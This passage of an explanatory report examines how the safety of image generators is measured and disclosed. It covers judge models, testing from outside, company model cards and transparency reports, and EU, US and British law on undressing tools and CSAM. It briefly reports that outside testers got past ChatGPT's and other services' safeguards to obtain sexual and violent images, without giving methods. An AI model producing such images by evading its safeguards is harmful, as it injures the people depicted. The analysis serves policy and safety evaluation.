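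Agreement between judges across many models is reassuring but doesn't settle which judge is right. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.943 between GPT-4o's and Q16's scores for violence across various models and settings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Two judges can correlate this strongly even if one always reports twice the rate of the other, or if both miss the same pictures.

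Scores are particularly unreliable when the model that judges the pictures also helped to make them, for example when researchers use NudeNet both to steer a generator away from nudity and to measure the result. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) therefore adds LLaVA and GPT-4o as independent judges. GPT-4o refused to score some unsafe pictures, so the researchers counted every refusal as unsafe. Excluding those pictures could have removed some of the worst ones from the results.

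### Testing from outside

Academic researchers mostly test open-weight models, often with the safeguards switched off. Leng and colleagues disabled every external safety mechanism to measure the models themselves. Adding a separate NSFW detector after one model, Bagel, cut its unsafe rate on one set of prompts from 47% to 27%. A business that runs the same model with good checks could have a much lower rate than the published one.

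Testing a hosted service from outside is harder. The tester sees a picture or a refusal, but usually can't tell which check caused the refusal or how close a picture came to being blocked. The company may close the tester's account or change its safeguards during the test. Outsiders also face the legal limits on testing for child sexual abuse material.

In 2026, outside testers obtained forbidden sexual and violent images from ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported that outside testers also obtained nude images from the two companies' newer models that year. After the ChatGPT findings were published in June, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt".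 Mindgard, the British security company that ran the ChatGPT test, said the changes did not completely solve the problem, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026).

Mindgard specialises in finding such weaknesses, so publicity is good for its business, but OpenAI's decision to add safeguards suggests that the weakness was real. The reports show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often, because a tester who publishes one forbidden picture could have needed two attempts or two thousand. OpenAI's own test gives a failure rate, but only for a fixed set of prompts, and people who want forbidden pictures can keep inventing new ones. Companies can make their tests more realistic by adding prompts that outsiders have used successfully, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o's image generator.

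### What to ask about a published rate

Two published rates for sexual content show why the details of measurement matter. OpenAI reports that Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 0.52% of sexual prompts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports a rate of 83.4% for Stable Diffusion 3 on explicit sexual content. Taken at face value, these rates would make OpenAI's model 160 times safer.

| Question | Sunburst, 0.52% | Stable Diffusion 3, 83.4% |
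|---|---|---|
| What did the testers test? | The model with OpenAI's checks | The model alone |
| Who chose the prompts, and how? | OpenAI wrote them to break its policy | Researchers kept those that worked on this model and FLUX |
| What counts as a failure? | A user would see an unsafe picture | Either of two pictures is unsafe |
| Who judged the pictures? | An automated grader applying OpenAI's policy | A model told which risky details to look for |
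| How many failures were there? | Probably one or two | Most of the prompts |
| How many harmless requests did it refuse? | OpenAI doesn't say | The test didn't measure this |

The answer to the first question probably explains most of the gap. OpenAI's checks blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and missed another 0.52%, so without those checks up to 90% might have produced an unsafe picture. The true figure could be lower, because OpenAI refuses some requests before generating anything, and some of those might have produced a harmless picture. But Sunburst's low rate is mainly evidence about OpenAI's checks, so it is of little use to someone choosing a model to run without them.

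## What companies disclose and what laws require

Most image companies don't publish how often their filters fail, so outsiders can't question those rates. The documents they publish instead vary widely, partly because the companies wrote them for different readers.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google issue a card with each new generator. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) covers a model from February 2026. Google has since released newer image models, and the most recent image card in its index, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, is the October card for Nano Banana 2.1. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) describes that model's training data in a format that EU law prescribes.

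Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* covers the year to April 2025. Ideogram's *Safety* is a short file that comes with Ideogram 4, an open-weight generator. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway, which makes video and image generators, tries to prevent the sexual exploitation of children. Adobe's page on Firefly is mainly about copyright.

The table shows what these documents contain. "Not found" means that the document lacks the information, though the company may publish it elsewhere.

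| Company | What the training-data filter removes | How the filter works | Checks during use | Safety test results | Reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Explicit materials"; the only example is sexual content involving a minor | Classifiers | Prompts, uploads and finished images | Rates for nine policy areas | Published separately |
| Microsoft | "Sensitive data" | Classifiers and Bing's safety filters | Prompts and finished images | In words only | Not found |
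| Google DeepMind | Not found | "Dataset filtering" | "Safety filtering" | Not found | Not found |
| Adobe | Not found | Not found | Prompts and finished images | Not found | Not found |
| Stability AI | NSFW images and known CSAM | Classifiers and hash lists | Prompts, uploads and finished images | No CSAM problems in any model | 13 |
| McDowell, for Runway | Sexual content involving adults or minors | Hash matching, classifiers and a language model | Uploads, and attempts to make CSAM | Not found | 516 |
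| Ideogram | "Multiple NSFW categories" | Not found | Prompts and finished images | Not found | Not found |

None of these documents gives the filter's threshold, the share of images it removed, or how often the service refuses acceptable requests.

None of them clearly states that the company removes violent pictures from its training data, either. Microsoft comes closest. In its model card, Microsoft lists violent, gory and sexual pictures as the kinds it wants the model to avoid and mentions "mitigations to the data", but doesn't say whether these include removing gore.

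Google's card contains 62 scores for picture quality and editing, each with a margin of error, and no score for safety. It lists six kinds of harmful content that Google tries to prevent, including sexually explicit content but not gore. Violence appears only as an example of harassment. The list comes from Google's rules for all its Gemini models, which is presumably why it includes bad medical advice even though this model generates images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) has the same list and the same six safety measures, so readers can't tell whether Google changed its filters between the two models.

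Microsoft tested MAI-Image-2.6 with adversarial prompts and found its safety "broadly consistent with the prior model version", but it gave no figure for either version, so the comparison means little. The data summary says that Microsoft used more than a billion images, some of them from a web crawl that drew heavily on a handful of large social platforms and image hosts. To explain how it filtered that crawl, Microsoft refers readers to section 3.2, which contains a single sentence: "Microsoft follows applicable laws and best practices to avoid or remove illegal content." Readers can't tell from this whether the filter left 300,000 explicit images in every billion or 3 million.

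Stability AI gives more figures than most companies, but several are zeros, which are hard to interpret without knowing how thorough the checks were. The company compared a subset of its training images with lists of known CSAM from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation and found no matches, but it doesn't give the size of the subset. In LAION-5B, about one entry in 1.8 million was suspected CSAM. If Stability AI's data had the same share, a random subset of a million images would have a 57% chance of containing none.

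The company also tested all its models with prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity, as a lawful stand-in for CSAM, and reported no CSAM-related problems. A British law enforcement unit helped test Stable Diffusion 3 before its release, and nobody managed to make it produce CSAM. The number of attempts would make these results much more useful. If testers see no failures in n independent attempts, the highest failure rate r that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies:

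(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

Thirty clean attempts therefore rule out failure rates above about 10%, while 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1%.

The counts of reports to NCMEC are also hard to compare. Stability AI sent 13 in a year and Runway sent 516 in 2025, but Runway may have had far more users or caught a larger share of the offenders. Stability AI also sometimes files several reports about one person. Its moderators review some material that its filters did not flag, so the company could estimate how much the filters miss, but the report gives no estimate.

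Black Forest Labs has disclosed more about its testing than most of these companies, though it reports failure rates only in relative terms. Midjourney's guidelines define gore more precisely than any document in the table, which helps users but doesn't show how well the company enforces the rule. Some of the most specific information about xAI's filters comes from the Canadian privacy commissioner.

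### How OpenAI's disclosures have changed

In 2022, OpenAI explained its training-data filter step by step, but its September 2026 card covers the training data in four sentences. Only one mentions explicit material, and in it OpenAI writes that its classifiers "help prevent or reduce" the use of such content. A reader can't tell from the card whether OpenAI still removes adult nudity or graphic violence, both of which it discussed in 2022.

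OpenAI now publishes much more about its tests. The 2026 card has 90 percentages, covering three outcomes for three models, overall and in nine policy areas. For a hosted service, these results are probably more useful than a description of the data filter, because users get the model together with all its checks. The data filter matters more for an open-weight model such as Ideogram 4.

The September card leaves out the rate of wrongful refusals and the share of violating images that each layer caught, both of which OpenAI had published for earlier generators.

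The nine policy areas also make it hard to find the rate for non-consensual intimate images. A fake nude of a real woman might count as "sexual", as "abuse", or as "other", a category that includes compromising pictures of real people, religious satire, and several other things. Yet in the same card, OpenAI warns that without safeguards, the new model's greater realism could make sexual deepfakes more convincing.

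### Whether companies have good reasons for saying little

Companies have a good reason to keep details such as a service's word list or the exact threshold of its output check private, because someone who knew them could adjust a request until it passed. This reason is much weaker for a training-data filter, which runs before anyone uses the model. Knowing that a filter removed 5% of the images, for example, doesn't help anyone obtain a forbidden picture.

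Secrecy can also harm people who rely on a safeguard. Stable Diffusion's safety checker was poorly documented, and although researchers worked out what it covered, a business could easily have wrongly assumed that it detected gore.

Companies also withhold information for competitive reasons, since a good filter is expensive to build and rivals would like to know where a company gets its pictures. Microsoft doesn't name the private datasets it acquired, because the contracts are confidential. But a company can publish a filter's recall and false positive rate without revealing how the filter works or which pictures it screened.

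Legal risk may be the hardest of these objections to answer. A company that publishes a failure rate gives plaintiffs a figure to quote in court, and one that reports CSAM in its training data reveals that it held illegal material. But vague assurances are risky too, as the lawsuits by Oregon and Virginia over Grok show.

Together, these reasons justify withholding word lists, the thresholds of live checks, and examples of requests that got through. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the categories a company filters, the share of training images it removes, or its rate of wrongful refusals. Without that information, outsiders can't distinguish a careful filter from a token one or find uneven failures, such as the racial gap that OpenAI disclosed in its CSAM classifier. A company could also give sensitive details to an independent tester and publish only the results, much as François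 and colleagues propose for CSAM classifiers.

### What each law covers

Laws could force companies to disclose more or filter better, but most of the relevant ones apply to only one part of the process. The table shows the state of the law in December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | What it requires | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training-data summary | Makers of general-purpose AI models | Publish a summary of the training content | Training data, through disclosure only |
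| EU AI Act, ban on undressing tools | Businesses that supply AI systems or use them professionally | Don't supply or use systems for sexual deepfakes or CSAM, and have adequate safeguards | The generator |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers who offer generative AI to Californians | Publish a summary of the training datasets | Training data, through disclosure only |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms, and people who publish images | Remove intimate images on request; don't publish them without consent | The platform and the person who publishes |
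| UK Online Safety Act and intimate-image offences | Platforms, and people who make or share images | Reduce the risk of illegal images and remove them; don't make or share them without consent | The platform and the user |

### Training-data summaries in the EU and California

The EU's disclosure rule has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The Commission's guidelines generally count a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. The rule also covers open-weight models, and providers of models already on the market when it took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement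 powers in August 2026, as the law firm Cooley confirms in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The Commission's template has a field for measures against illegal content, so a company can fill it in without mentioning lawful nudity or gore. Microsoft filled it in with its single sentence about laws and best practices. *MAI-Image-2* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave Microsoft's summary for an earlier generator a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary's section on data processing, where a reader would look for an account of filtering, scored 17% for completeness, the lowest of any section.

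California's Assembly Bill 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose. In its summary, Microsoft ticked "Yes" to the question of whether the dataset was cleaned or modified before training. Elsewhere in the summary, it lists removing sensitive content as one purpose of its filtering.

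Neither law requires a company to filter anything. A developer that trained on unfiltered web images could comply with both by disclosing that it had done so, although possessing CSAM would still be a crime.

### The EU's ban on undressing tools

An EU ban that applies to the generators themselves took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the legal text.

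A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make such pictures, or if it offers one in which they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them. The maker of a general-purpose photo editor could therefore break the ban even if it never wanted anyone to use the editor to undress people.

The lawmakers explained their reasoning in the regulation's recitals, which help courts interpret the law but don't bind anyone on their own. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abusive users. A company doesn't have to use any particular safeguard, but it must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the forbidden pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely.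 A company would struggle to demonstrate this without test results, but it doesn't have to publish them.

The law doesn't specify how low a failure rate has to be. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final version may make the requirement clearer.

The ban would not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok. It applies to exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, among other body parts, but not to partly nude pictures in which these stay covered, so it usually would not apply to a picture of a stranger edited to wear a bikini. CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images included people in swimwear and underwear, so an unknown but possibly large share of them would be lawful under this rule.

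The ban also doesn't treat changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture as manipulation, as long as the edit exposes nothing more. It therefore allows the background edits to classic nudes that the photographer complained Photoshop interfered with. A company may also offer a tool for making nude pictures of real people if it can reliably collect and demonstrate their consent.

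It is less clear how the ban applies to open-weight models. The second kind of violation covers only systems that can produce the forbidden pictures "without requiring significant technical modification". Training a filtered model on thousands of explicit images might well count as significant. Installing an add-on that somebody else has trained takes much less effort, and the text doesn't settle whether that counts. When people misuse a system, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, which probably means a lighter duty for a company that can't recall its model files.

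The ban mostly doesn't cover private users either. It prohibits "deployers" from using a system to make such pictures, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A student at home who uses AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image therefore doesn't break this rule, though criminal law may still apply.

For CSAM, an exception allows tests of whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence. This could let some European developers test directly what OpenAI says US law prevents it from testing, much as the British plan for authorised testers would.

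Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so an undressing site with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000. A fine of that size is a weak deterrent if the owner can open another site.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest undressing sites were still online the day the ban took effect. Most of the biggest sites were accessible in at least two EU countries, and outsiders could not verify their safeguards. The first day is too early to judge enforcement, but regulators will need a way to test these sites.

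### US and British rules on intimate images

US and British regulators have focused on removing images that people have already posted, as ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* points out. In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-made one. Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required websites and apps that mainly host their users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal requirement.

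The Act doesn't require image generators to block any requests. If the @Grok account posted an intimate deepfake in a public thread, X would have to remove it if the person in it asked. But the Act wouldn't require anyone to stop a user from making the same picture in a private app and keeping it. Victims also have to find a picture before they can request its removal, and by then other people may have saved copies.

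British law goes further by also punishing the person who makes the picture. Sharing a real or fake intimate image without consent was already an offence, and since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create a fake one of an adult or ask someone else to do so. The British definition of an intimate image is wider than the EU's because it includes images of people whose genitals, buttocks or breasts are covered only by underwear, though it is less clear whether it includes images of people in bikinis.

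Platforms have separate duties under the Online Safety Act, and Ofcom is investigating X under that law. In December 2025, the British government announced plans to ban undressing tools. The ban would make the people who build and supply these tools liable, as well as those who use them. None of these British rules requires a developer to filter its training data or disclose what the data contains.
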